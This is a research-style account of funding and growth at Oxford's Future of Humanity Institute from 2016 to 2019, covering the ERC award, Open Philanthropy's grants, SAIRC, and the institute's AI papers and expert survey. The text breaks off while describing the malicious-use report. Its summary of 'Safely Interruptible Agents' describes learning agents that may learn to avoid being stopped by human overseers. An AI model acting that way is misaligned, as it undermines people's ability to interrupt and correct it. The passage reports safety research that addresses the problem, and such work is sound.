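# Grants and growth at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2016–2019

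## The institute, its public reports and its finances in 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page, directed it until it shut down in April 2024. Its main subject was existential risk. *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017) gives Bostrom's definition of the term as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential.

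The institute began with a small part of a donation that the entrepreneur James Martin made to Oxford. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that seed money could pay a few people for three years. A decade later FHI was attracting much larger sums. The European Research Council made an award to Bostrom in 2015, and from 2016 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now known as Coefficient Giving, gave grants directly to the institute. Those grants totalled more than $20 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. Judging what the money did for FHI's work on AI requires some idea of what the institute was doing, and who was funding it, before most of the money arrived, and 2016 is the best single year to examine for that.

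FHI sorted its research into four areas, defined in its update for the first quarter of 2017. Macrostrategy was research on which considerations matter most for humanity's long-term future. AI safety was technical computer science research on making AI systems behave as intended. AI strategy covered how geopolitics, institutions and long-run trends would affect the development of advanced AI; from late 2017 FHI called this work AI governance. The fourth area, biotechnology safety or "biorisk", dealt with especially dangerous pathogens.

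FHI's researchers moved between the four areas. In 2016 the philosopher Toby Ord drafted a paper on what the atomic bomb project could teach people working on AI, began preparing a book on existential risk and advised Britain's Department for International Development. Eric Drexler, best known for early writing on nanotechnology, worked on AI safety and helped run a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing. Because of this overlap, dividing a gift to FHI as a whole among the four areas involves guesswork.

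### Kinds of money

General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on any of its work. A restricted grant pays only for a named project, post or programme. For example, if a funder gives money for a biosecurity researcher, the institute cannot use it to hire a programmer. Reserves are money held back for future costs, often measured in the months of spending they would cover.

Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's revenue and expenses at around £1 million a year each, and its unrestricted reserves at about £327,000, or roughly four months of spending. Most of the income came from academic grants, which arrived in irregular lumps and were hard to predict. FHI could therefore rarely make a job offer that did not depend on a grant application, and it could seldom promise researchers that their pay would continue between grants.

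Pledged, committed and spent money also differ. A pledge is a promise of future money, sometimes spread over several years and sometimes subject to a condition. Committed money is already obligated to a particular use, such as the rest of the salary on a two-year contract, but may not have been spent yet. If a donor promises in 2016 to pay a salary for five years, the whole sum can count towards that year's pledges while adding almost nothing to that year's spending. FHI included pledges when it wrote in early 2017 that its "current funds plus pledged income" should last until early 2020. That estimate assumed three new hires and no further growth, with spending of about £1.3 million in 2017.

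### The reports

FHI told the public about its work in a run of short posts on its website. They were newsletters more than accounts. FHI used them mainly to list papers, talks, hires and departures, and money usually got a short paragraph or nothing at all. In order, they are:

- Summer 2016, on the second quarter of the year, with a paper written jointly with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and two new AI researchers.
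- Autumn 2016, on July to September. FHI's own summary mentions three new papers, the hiring of the philosopher William MacAskill, four interns and a summer research fellow.
- The *Annual Review 2016*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates to 25 January 2017.
- The first quarter of 2017, with the definitions and the spending forecast above.
- The second quarter of 2017, in which FHI repeated the forecast and reported 50% more office space.
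- Autumn 2017, on the third quarter, when Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, was spending a sabbatical year with FHI and organising its AI strategy team.
- Winter 2017, on the last quarter, with the launch of the Governance of AI Program (GovAI) under Bostrom and Dafoe.

The last quarterly post found covers the end of 2017, and later reporting is scattered. For instance, GovAI published its own annual report for 2019, which Anderljung announced in *GovAI 2019 Annual Report*, a post on the EA Forum, an online discussion board. FHI's regular reporting is therefore fullest for the period before its largest award, in 2018.

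### The Annual Review as a baseline

FHI reported in its *Annual Review 2016* that it had grown by a third during the year, to around 24 people, including researchers, research associates and support staff. Associates could have their main job elsewhere. Dafoe was an associate while teaching at Yale, as was Jan Leike after moving to DeepMind. FHI therefore probably had fewer than 24 people on its payroll, though it gave no separate count.

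FHI grew by a third to 24 people, which implies that it started with about 18. It named seven new staff and three departures, a net gain of four. New associates or temporary staff may explain the other two or so.

The seven hires were not all for AI work:

- Three worked on AI. They were Leike, Miles Brundage and Carrick Flynn, whom FHI hired as a research project manager and who spent much of the year on AI strategy.
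- Piers Millett came to work on biosecurity, in a post that Open Philanthropy supported.
- Kathryn Mecrow joined as an administrator.
- MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, both philosophers, came to set up a proposed Oxford institute for the academic study of effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

Fewer than half of the new staff worked directly on AI safety or AI governance, so the overall growth rate is a poor measure of how much the institute's work in those two fields grew.

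FHI wrote that it had raised £1.4 million in new pledged funding in 2016, but it did not break the sum down. It named two sources in the fundraising section. One was a share of a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, for the new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The other was Luke Ding, a private donor, who offered to pay MacAskill's full salary for five years. Ding also offered to pay Greaves for four years from mid-2017 if FHI could not find the money elsewhere.

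Both sources were tied to particular purposes, and Ding's had nothing to do with AI. Ding's promise to pay Greaves was a fallback that might never be needed, and FHI did not say whether the £1.4 million included it. That total exceeds a year of FHI's spending at the time, but it would be a mistake to treat it as income for 2016. If FHI counted Ding's offer, at least part of the total was for salaries extending into the next decade.

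The *Annual Review* does not disclose that the European Research Council and Open Philanthropy were paying for work at FHI. The council does not appear in it at all. Its award dated from 2015, so it would not have belonged among new pledges for 2016, but Open Philanthropy listed the council among FHI's current funders a few months later. The review mentions Open Philanthropy only in a long list of organisations with which FHI had "engaged", alongside Barclays and the cryptocurrency project Ethereum.

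### The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre

The most important AI grant behind the hires of 2016 came from a different programme. In January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston. That summer FLI picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, from Musk and Open Philanthropy, for up to three years. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists only one grant for a research centre, worth $1.5 million, with Bostrom as the lead investigator. That centre became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy research.

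SAIRC took more than a fifth of the planned round. Spread evenly over three years, the grant would have been $500,000 a year, a large sum for an institute with annual expenses of about £1 million, even with Cambridge as a partner. The $1.5 million is the amount the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended, and the final payment may have differed. FLI gives a total of $6.5 million for the round on its later page about the completed programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

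Open Philanthropy had thus funded this programme before it gave anything to FHI directly. Its part was modest, since FLI advertised the whole programme at $11 million and Musk had promised $10 million of that, leaving roughly $1 million. These figures don't show how much of Open Philanthropy's money, if any, went to SAIRC.

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at FHI, won a separate grant in the same round. His project was about how a computer can infer what people want from what they choose. Existing algorithms assumed that people plan perfectly, so they would infer that someone who puts off a task does not care about it. Evans proposed to develop algorithms that allow for procrastination, impulse and limited planning, and to compare the preferences they inferred with people's own accounts.

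In December 2015 FHI advertised four postdoctoral posts, open to people with backgrounds in computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy or philosophy (Conn, 2015, *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*). By the summer of 2016 it had hired Leike as a machine learning research fellow and Brundage as a policy research fellow. FHI described both as part of SAIRC in its Summer 2016 update.

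The FLI programme is a much more likely source of Brundage's salary than Open Philanthropy's general support, at least at first, although FHI did not publish a budget showing which fund paid whom. The hire could easily be credited to Open Philanthropy because Brundage became central to FHI's work on AI policy in 2017, when that grant was also arriving. SAIRC paid for less than a year of full-time work from its technical researcher, Leike. MIRI (2016), the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reported in December that Leike had joined DeepMind's safety team. He remained an FHI associate.

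### AI work in 2016

FHI's best-known technical result of the year came from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If a person sometimes stops a robot to prevent an accident, the interruptions change the reward it learns from, and it may learn to avoid being stopped. Armstrong and Orseau showed that an overseer can repeatedly interrupt certain kinds of learning agent, though not all, without this effect. FHI counted more than a hundred media articles about the paper.

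The paper came out of a regular collaboration between FHI and DeepMind, whose researchers met weekly and held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London. Orseau told the University of Oxford that the collaboration was one of the first steps toward AI safety research and that the two groups would work together again. The monthly seminars were still running in early 2017. All of this predates Open Philanthropy's general support.

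Leike and two MIRI researchers presented a solution to the long-standing problem in game theory of how players who each try to predict the others can start from beliefs broad enough to include what the others will really do. Evans led two papers with outside co-authors. One sets out a general way for a human to step in while an agent is learning, whatever the agent's internal design, and the other studies agents that incur a penalty for observing their reward. Armstrong and Evans both held fellowships in the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. The initiative's name suggests another private donor, whom FHI did not mention in its fundraising summary.

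On AI strategy, Bostrom finished a paper on how openly AI developers should share their work. Sharing builds trust and speeds up some kinds of research, but it can create risks, such as intensifying a race between developers. Brundage built a game-theoretic model of the same question. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released a working paper on what good policy for superintelligent machines would need to achieve, and Flynn and Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, gave evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament. In October the committee cited his evidence in a report recommending a standing commission on AI.

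For 2017 FHI planned to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus". It was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top US university, and it wanted more research on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives unexpectedly soon. FHI did not name the specialist, but the description fits Dafoe, who was working at the institute by that autumn. The plan appeared in January 2017, about two months before Open Philanthropy published its general-support grant. FHI may have known by then that the money was coming, but it already had most of the people it needed for the shift, with Brundage there through SAIRC, Flynn on the staff and Dafoe as an associate.

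## The European Research Council award to Nick Bostrom

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research for the European Union, chose Bostrom for an Advanced Grant in 2015. These grants go to established research leaders who propose ambitious new work. In Bostrom's round, they were worth up to €2.5 million over five years, according to *ERC Advanced Grant*, a page in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Research Professional News (2015) reported that the ERC funded 190 of 2,287 proposals in that round, including 34 of 525 in the social sciences and humanities, Bostrom's group.

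Oxford announced the award on 25 August 2015 in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*. The exact sum was €2,066,976, for a project running from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2020, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty and Precaution*, a third-party copy of the EU's open data. Four of the project's five years fell in 2016–2019, and FHI could plan on the money before any of Open Philanthropy's grants arrived.

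The award came to about €413,000 a year if spread evenly, or around £350,000 at 2016 and 2017 exchange rates. That was roughly a third of FHI's annual spending at the time. The award also covered Oxford's indirect costs, so not all of it would have gone on research.

The last reporting period on CORDIS runs to 31 March 2021, six months past the planned end. An extension is the most likely explanation, though CORDIS gives no reason for the later date. The report for that period, *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, describes a mid-2020 workshop as a future event, so FHI probably wrote it before then, well before the period ended.

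### The problem and the plan

Bostrom's project, UnPrEDICT, aimed to improve on the precautionary principle. In its usual form, the principle is that people should guard against a grave harm even if scientists have not yet settled how likely it is, and can relax the precautions once research has resolved the uncertainty.

For some technologies, however, the research itself is dangerous. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a virus, for example to make it spread more easily, partly to learn how a pandemic might start. If the altered virus escapes, the experiment could cause the disaster the scientists hoped to prevent. Trials of geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, raise a similar problem. Advice to take care until more is known does not help anyone decide whether to run such experiments.

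Bostrom also objected that the principle leaves out moral uncertainty. In the official objective on CORDIS, he wrote that many decisions depend more on ethical assumptions than on open scientific questions. One such assumption is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. At 3% a year, a harm a century away counts about a nineteenth as much as the same harm today, while at zero it counts in full. No experiment can show which rate is right, yet the choice could easily determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

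The plan had three parts. The team would start with methods for making decisions when people do not know which ethical view is correct, borrowing from voting theory. One such method gives each ethical view votes according to how plausible it seems. The team also wanted to find out which ethical assumptions make the largest practical difference.

It would then combine these methods with ways of handling ignorance about facts. The objective has three examples of such ignorance:

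- Information hazards are risks from spreading true information, such as how to make a pathogen more deadly.
- Anthropic shadow is a bias in the historical record. Nobody survives an extinction to write it down, so a species looking back at its own past will never find one, however likely it was.
- Model uncertainty is the possibility that the model behind a risk estimate is wrong.

Finally, the team would draw practical rules from three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and machine intelligence. AI was one part of a project about risky decisions in general.

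The team made uneven progress on this plan. CORDIS describes work by Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher, and colleagues on whether anthropic shadow leads people to underestimate the risk of nuclear war. Research on moral uncertainty about digital minds had produced promising results but was not ready for publication. The last report still listed the general framework, Bostrom's main promise, as future work. None of the titles of the 14 publications in CORDIS's entry for *Uncertainty and Precaution* suggests a full replacement for the precautionary principle, although several of the publications deal with parts of the problem.

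### Two changes in the record

Oxford announced the project as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats". CORDIS lists it with "Environmental" in place of "Ethical". "Environmental" is the earlier wording, used in the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015), which is dated 3 June, almost three months before Oxford's announcement.

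Either word fits the acronym. The ERC considered the proposal in a panel on "Environment, space and population", according to its *ERC-2014-AdG Panel Members List* (2015), and the panel's subject might explain the choice of word. Oxford's version describes the project better, since much of it was moral philosophy and little concerned the environment.

The other, more substantial change was to the case studies. The original objective included geoengineering, but in the last report FHI replaced it with information hazards, while keeping machine intelligence. FHI gave no reason in that report. Information hazards were already in the plan as a source of uncertainty, and the institute was publishing on them in biotechnology, so the change may just have brought the plan into line with what the researchers were doing.

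### The AI papers

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world benefits when AI developers promptly publish their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought it mostly does in the near term, because people can copy software and ideas at almost no cost. For the long term, he looked at two problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever has such AI uses it for the common good.

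His main worry was that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. If a safety method takes six months to build and test after the AI is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can wait and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a rival go first. Developers in a close race would also be tempted to skip safeguards if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. As the number of competitors grows, so does the chance that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

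Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It reduces the chance that a small group will keep the gains from AI for itself, which was one of Musk's stated reasons for helping to found OpenAI. It also lets outsiders check safety work. This scrutiny may help safety more than performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about how well it performs.

He therefore judged different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques looked clearly good to him, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He considered sharing code and basic science riskier, at least near the arrival of advanced AI. A developer could publish freely at first and stop later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a firm promise to share the benefits.

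The answer also depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI sooner, since some of them might live to benefit from it, while someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about reducing existential risk. In the ERC proposal, Bostrom had described decisions like this one, which depend as much on an ethical assumption as on a fact.

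The openness paper also contains an early form of the argument in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 2017 he imagined a cheap engineered organism against which defence is very expensive. In a world of many independent powers, he thought, someone would eventually release it by accident, as blackmail or in war. The 2019 paper generalises this into the hypothesis that there is some level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing great harm, there is no effective global governance, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose destruction.

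One of his thought experiments is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Bostrom concluded that a general ability to protect such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. The hypothesis thus gives a reason to reconsider mass surveillance and a single world order, though both carry a large risk of tyranny. The argument applies to any powerful technology, including AI, but when reporting to the ERC, FHI connected the paper mainly with the case studies on information hazards and biosecurity.

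Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) belongs more directly to the machine intelligence case study. Many discussions of superintelligence, including Bostrom's own, had centred on a single agent pursuing its goals across every domain. Drexler argued that very advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating, designing or writing software. Some services would help people develop new ones, so progress could accelerate without any one system rewriting itself. Together the services could outperform people at almost everything, even though none had broad, long-term goals.

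If Drexler is right, developers have more options for control. For instance, they could use one system to propose plans and others to criticise them, and leave the choice to people. But even with useful services available, someone could still build a dangerous agent or misuse the services.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, addresses the political problem. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits so large that they amount to a noticeable share of the world economy. A company with ordinary profits would owe nothing. Companies give up little by committing early, when none of them expects to earn that much.

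The proposal fits Bostrom's earlier argument in the openness paper that developers in a race have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits even when they lose. Enforcement is an obvious weakness, because a company that became rich enough to owe the money might also have the power to avoid paying it.

FHI listed two further AI-related papers under the grant. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) works out which considerations should get extra weight in long-term AI policy because of the unusual features of superintelligence. CORDIS lists it under its earlier title, *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) is about whether attackers or defenders gain more as both sides invest more, and argues that in some cases growing investment helps attackers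 at first and defenders later.

### Who paid for the papers

A publication on the CORDIS list has some connection with the grant, but the ERC did not necessarily pay for all or even most of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, is on the list although one of its two authors, Nate Soares, worked at MIRI.

The list has also changed. The copy at Opendata, web and dolomites, with entries last updated in April 2020, has 13 publications. The current list has 14. It omits two of the earlier publications, including one on why alien civilisations might be lying dormant, and adds three, including Drexler's report, which FHI had already published in 2019.

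The openness paper has the strongest link to the grant, because it acknowledges ERC funding and gives the grant number. However, a correction added this acknowledgement in August 2019, more than two years after the paper appeared in a journal. The correction may only have fixed an oversight. The timing is consistent with ERC support, because Bostrom (2016) released the first version as an FHI technical report after the grant began. FHI's website also listed *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as an UnPrEDICT publication. Bostrom led the project and wrote both papers alone, so the ERC probably paid for at least some of the work.

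*The Windfall Clause* is harder to credit to the ERC. The University of Oxford described the report as work of the Centre for the Governance of AI in *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research. The centre was a group within FHI that Open Philanthropy also supported. Dafoe directed it and co-wrote three of the six publications discussed here: *The Windfall Clause*, *Policy Desiderata* and the paper on offence and defence.

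According to the same case study, Oxford employed Dafoe from September 2018 and Garfinkel from October. The first version of *Policy Desiderata* dates from 2016, when Dafoe was still teaching at Yale, so Yale probably paid for some of that work too. The philosophy faculty employed Drexler from March 2018, the year before his report appeared, but he had been working on AI safety at FHI since at least 2016. Without a budget showing who paid each salary, it is unclear how much of the work on these papers the ERC funded.

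## Open Philanthropy's grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy gave FHI two grants before its much larger award of 2018. In September 2016 it gave £88,922 ($115,652) for FHI to hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In March 2017 it gave £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in general support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), the two were conceptually one grant, and the larger part came later for logistical reasons.

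The general support grant and the Millett grant total £1,709,374. In its update for the first quarter of 2017, FHI reported a grant of roughly £1.7 million that quarter. The general support alone would round to £1.6 million, so FHI's figure probably includes the Millett grant, although that grant dated from 2016. If so, adding the Millett grant to FHI's figure would count it twice.

The Millett grant was restricted and made up about 5% of the total. Its effect is the easiest to trace. Millett had been acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and by early November 2016 he was taking part in a workshop for FHI. In 2017, still working outside AI, he briefed the World Health Organization on which pathogens to prioritise, published two papers in the journal *Health Security* and worked on the cost-effectiveness of ways to reduce biological risks.

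### The reserves

FHI planned to put £1 million of the general support, more than 60% of the grant, into its unrestricted reserves, which would raise them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. It planned to spend the other £620,000 or so on new junior staff.

How long the reserves would last depends on how much FHI was spending:

| Annual spending | Reserves of £327,000 | Reserves of £1.327 million |
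|---|---|---|
| £1 million (FHI's expenses before the grant) | about 4 months | about 16 months |
| £1.3 million (FHI's plan for 2017) | about 3 months | about 12 months |

The grant roughly quadrupled FHI's cover in either case, but growth would use up some of the extra protection.

The larger reserves made it easier to hire people and to keep them between irregular academic grants. Suppose FHI wanted to offer someone a two-year contract costing £120,000 while it waited to hear about a grant application. If the application failed, the contract would take more than a third of the old reserves but only about 9% of the new ones. With the larger reserves, FHI could make the offer at once instead of asking the candidate to wait for the grant decision.

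If the application succeeded, the reserves would remain untouched and could back another offer. The same £1 million could therefore help FHI hire several people without being spent on their salaries, which makes the effect of the reserves very hard to identify from a list of hires.

Even so, Open Philanthropy's grant could support FHI for only part of the period to early 2020. FHI's forecast that its money would last until then was based on all its funding. At £1.3 million a year, FHI would spend nearly £3.6 million from April 2017 to the start of 2020. The enlarged reserves and the money for junior staff came to about £1.95 million, enough for 18 months. FHI must have been relying on other grants and pledges for most of the rest, and the European Research Council award still had three and a half years to run.

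In its second-quarter update, FHI said it would probably use further donations for machine learning, technical AI safety and AI strategy. It did not mention funding in its autumn and winter updates.

### Beckstead's case

Nick Beckstead investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. His case for it, set out in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), relied heavily on his assessment of Bostrom, whom he considered a particularly original thinker on AI and global catastrophic risks. He thought *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, was FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis to date of the risks from advanced AI. A key potential benefit of the grant was an increase in Bostrom's output.

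Beckstead was also impressed by the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's other researchers, and by how closely their values matched those of effective altruism. He valued the technical collaboration with DeepMind because DeepMind was a leading AI developer. FHI could use money immediately, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and track record on strategic questions about advanced AI.

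The argument about Bostrom's output is the weakest part of this case. Open Philanthropy acknowledged on the same page that his own work already had funding. More colleagues or less fundraising might still have helped him, but Open Philanthropy did not explain how reserves and junior hires would help him produce more work.

Open Philanthropy filed the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, but FHI could spend the money on any of its work. Counting the full £1.6 million as AI spending would therefore be an overestimate, and nobody outside FHI can work out by how much.

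### Four reservations

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about FHI alongside its case for funding it. It had the impression that FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior researcher, who might have helped them choose better projects or carry them out more effectively. FHI described plans to deal with this in its 2017 posts. By July it wanted to make its research management "more modular", and by the autumn Owen Cotton-Barratt was planning a training scheme for researchers. Some junior people were already working with a senior colleague. Three interns were helping Owain Evans with AI safety research, and a fourth, Clare Lyle, was working with Miles Brundage. That is a modest amount of supervision, and the posts do not show whether the plans improved it.

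Open Philanthropy also thought that Bostrom was responsible for a substantial fraction of FHI's most important work. Since he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, it worried that doubling FHI's funding would produce much less than double the results. It added that Bostrom had chosen to divide his time this way, and that this was not necessarily unreasonable.

FHI's output in 2017 is a partial answer. People other than Bostrom led the survey of AI experts, the report on malicious uses of AI and "Trial without Error", a paper by Evans's team on having a person intervene to keep a learning agent from causing a catastrophe. But the survey credits Bostrom with inspiring it, and he became co-director of GovAI. A longer list of papers also doesn't show that any of them mattered as much as *Superintelligence*.

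Open Philanthropy's third concern was FHI's limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy. But in September 2017 Brundage spoke to a parliamentary group on AI, and he and Allan Dafoe produced FHI's written evidence for a House of Lords committee, according to FHI's autumn update (2017). FHI researchers had also reviewed more than a hundred possible policies on existential risk for the Finnish government and recommended three. FHI later reported that Finland's president had followed its advice in raising biological risks at the UN General Assembly.

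The Finnish project had begun at the Global Priorities Project, a separate group whose policy work had since moved to FHI, and some of FHI's policy experience came from that group. FHI also lost policy experience when Sebastian Farquhar, who had led the Finnish work, left to start a doctorate, and Niel Bowerman, who had given evidence to a European Parliament committee, left for a project on AI policy in the US government.

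Finally, Open Philanthropy doubted FHI's technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. It feared that FHI would lose credibility or overlook important points, but hoped that recent and forthcoming hires would help. One recent hire, Jan Leike, had already left for DeepMind. Brundage co-wrote a review of deep reinforcement learning for an engineering journal. Late in 2017, FHI advertised a two-year post in technical AI safety, which suggests that it still wanted more expertise. In biotechnology, FHI described Millett as an international policy specialist, so his arrival probably added more policy experience than technical knowledge.

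### Six questions for later

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whom FHI had hired and what the new staff had done, and to ask separately about Millett's work. It also wanted to know which piece of FHI's research had mattered most, whether the larger reserves had helped, how joint work with companies such as DeepMind was progressing, and whether FHI was raising money from other funders.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its answers to the questions. Its decision to give FHI far more in 2018 suggests that it was satisfied overall, but it did not go through them when it announced that award.

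According to FHI's posts, its seminars with DeepMind continued through 2017, and Eric Drexler was due to present his work on AI services there at the end of the year. FHI also joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded to work out good practice in AI development. Andrew Snyder-Beattie had led a large grant proposal that was shortlisted by spring 2017, but FHI did not give the result in its later updates that year.

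Most of the grant went into reserves, so the question about reserves matters most in judging it. FHI did not report in its 2017 updates that it had drawn on the reserves, or that they had allowed it to make an offer it could not have made before.

### Growth in 2017 and the founding of GovAI

In the second quarter of 2017, FHI secured extra office space to share with the proposed institute for effective altruism. This is poor evidence of the grant's effect, because FHI had already said in its *Annual Review* that January that Oxford was likely to provide another suite in the same building.

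In its second- and third-quarter updates, FHI announced four departures and two new members of staff, an administrator and a web officer. FHI did grow in AI strategy, but much of that growth came from people who may not have been on its payroll. Dafoe was on sabbatical from Yale when he wrote a research agenda for AI strategy. Jade Leung, who was studying how to govern emerging technologies, joined as a doctoral student. Tamay Besiroglu came as an intern to model races between AI developers.

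Ben Garfinkel, who was working on the international governance of AI, may have arrived at FHI before the general support. The participant list for a February 2017 workshop gives his affiliation as FHI. The list seems to show affiliations at the time of the workshop, since it places one participant at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had moved to OpenAI by the time it was published. Oxford later dated Garfinkel's and Dafoe's employment at the university from autumn 2018, so it is unclear how FHI supported them in 2017.

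In the last quarter of the year, FHI turned this group into GovAI. According to FHI's winter update (2018), the programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity but focus on more advanced future systems. It was already looking for researchers and administrators.

Open Philanthropy later wrote on its page about the 2018 award, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, that its earlier grants had "helped fund part of" the programme. It mentioned both the biosecurity grant and the general support, but only the general support could plausibly have paid for AI governance. This is the most direct public evidence that the 2017 money supported AI work, but it doesn't show how much went to GovAI or whether the programme would have started anyway. FHI had already planned its shift towards AI strategy before Open Philanthropy announced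 the general support, so the grant may have mattered more to how quickly and securely the group could grow than to whether it started.

Luke Muehlhauser later wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy often could not tell which policies would help. For instance, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund research that could help settle such questions and efforts to bring capable people into the field, and Muehlhauser cited GovAI as an example of both.

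### The survey of AI experts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) was FHI's most widely discussed paper of the year. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, ranked it 16th among the year's most discussed academic papers. Its five authors included Dafoe, Evans and the lead author, Katja Grace, an FHI associate who also worked at AI Impacts, a small research group.

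The researchers wrote to all 1,634 people they could contact who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

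The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years of 2016 and a 10% chance within nine. Respondents disagreed widely. The 50% point was 30 years away for those who had taken their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who had taken theirs in North America.

The wording of the questions also had a large effect. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within about 120 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap of more than 70 years is a good reason not to treat the 45-year figure as a precise expert judgment.

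Grace and colleagues compared the people who replied with those who did not, and described the differences as small. But in their data, non-respondents averaged about 65% more citations and two and a half more years in the field. These differences are less worrying because neither citations nor seniority predicted people's forecasts within the sample.

Later surveys used nearly the same questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), compared the dates at which respondents saw a 50% chance:

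| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers from the added ones gave similar answers, so the wider sample probably does not explain the change.

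*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from a different panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. This date is not directly comparable with 2047, because the panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, on a definition limited to non-physical work. The date also assumes that they will agree before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

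The researchers collected the original survey's answers in May and June 2016, so the 2017 general support cannot have paid for them. In January 2017, FHI described the survey as complete. The 2017 grant could at most have helped with the last stages of the paper. The authors thanked Open Philanthropy, FHI and the Future of Life Institute for their support. One possible reason for thanking Open Philanthropy is a separate $32,000 grant it made to AI Impacts in December 2016, listed in Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support*.

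### The report on malicious uses of AI

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Brundage and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led a workshop in Oxford on how people might misuse AI. On the first day, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, robotics and other fields discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and practical. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out a year later with 26 authors, seven of them affiliated with FHI.

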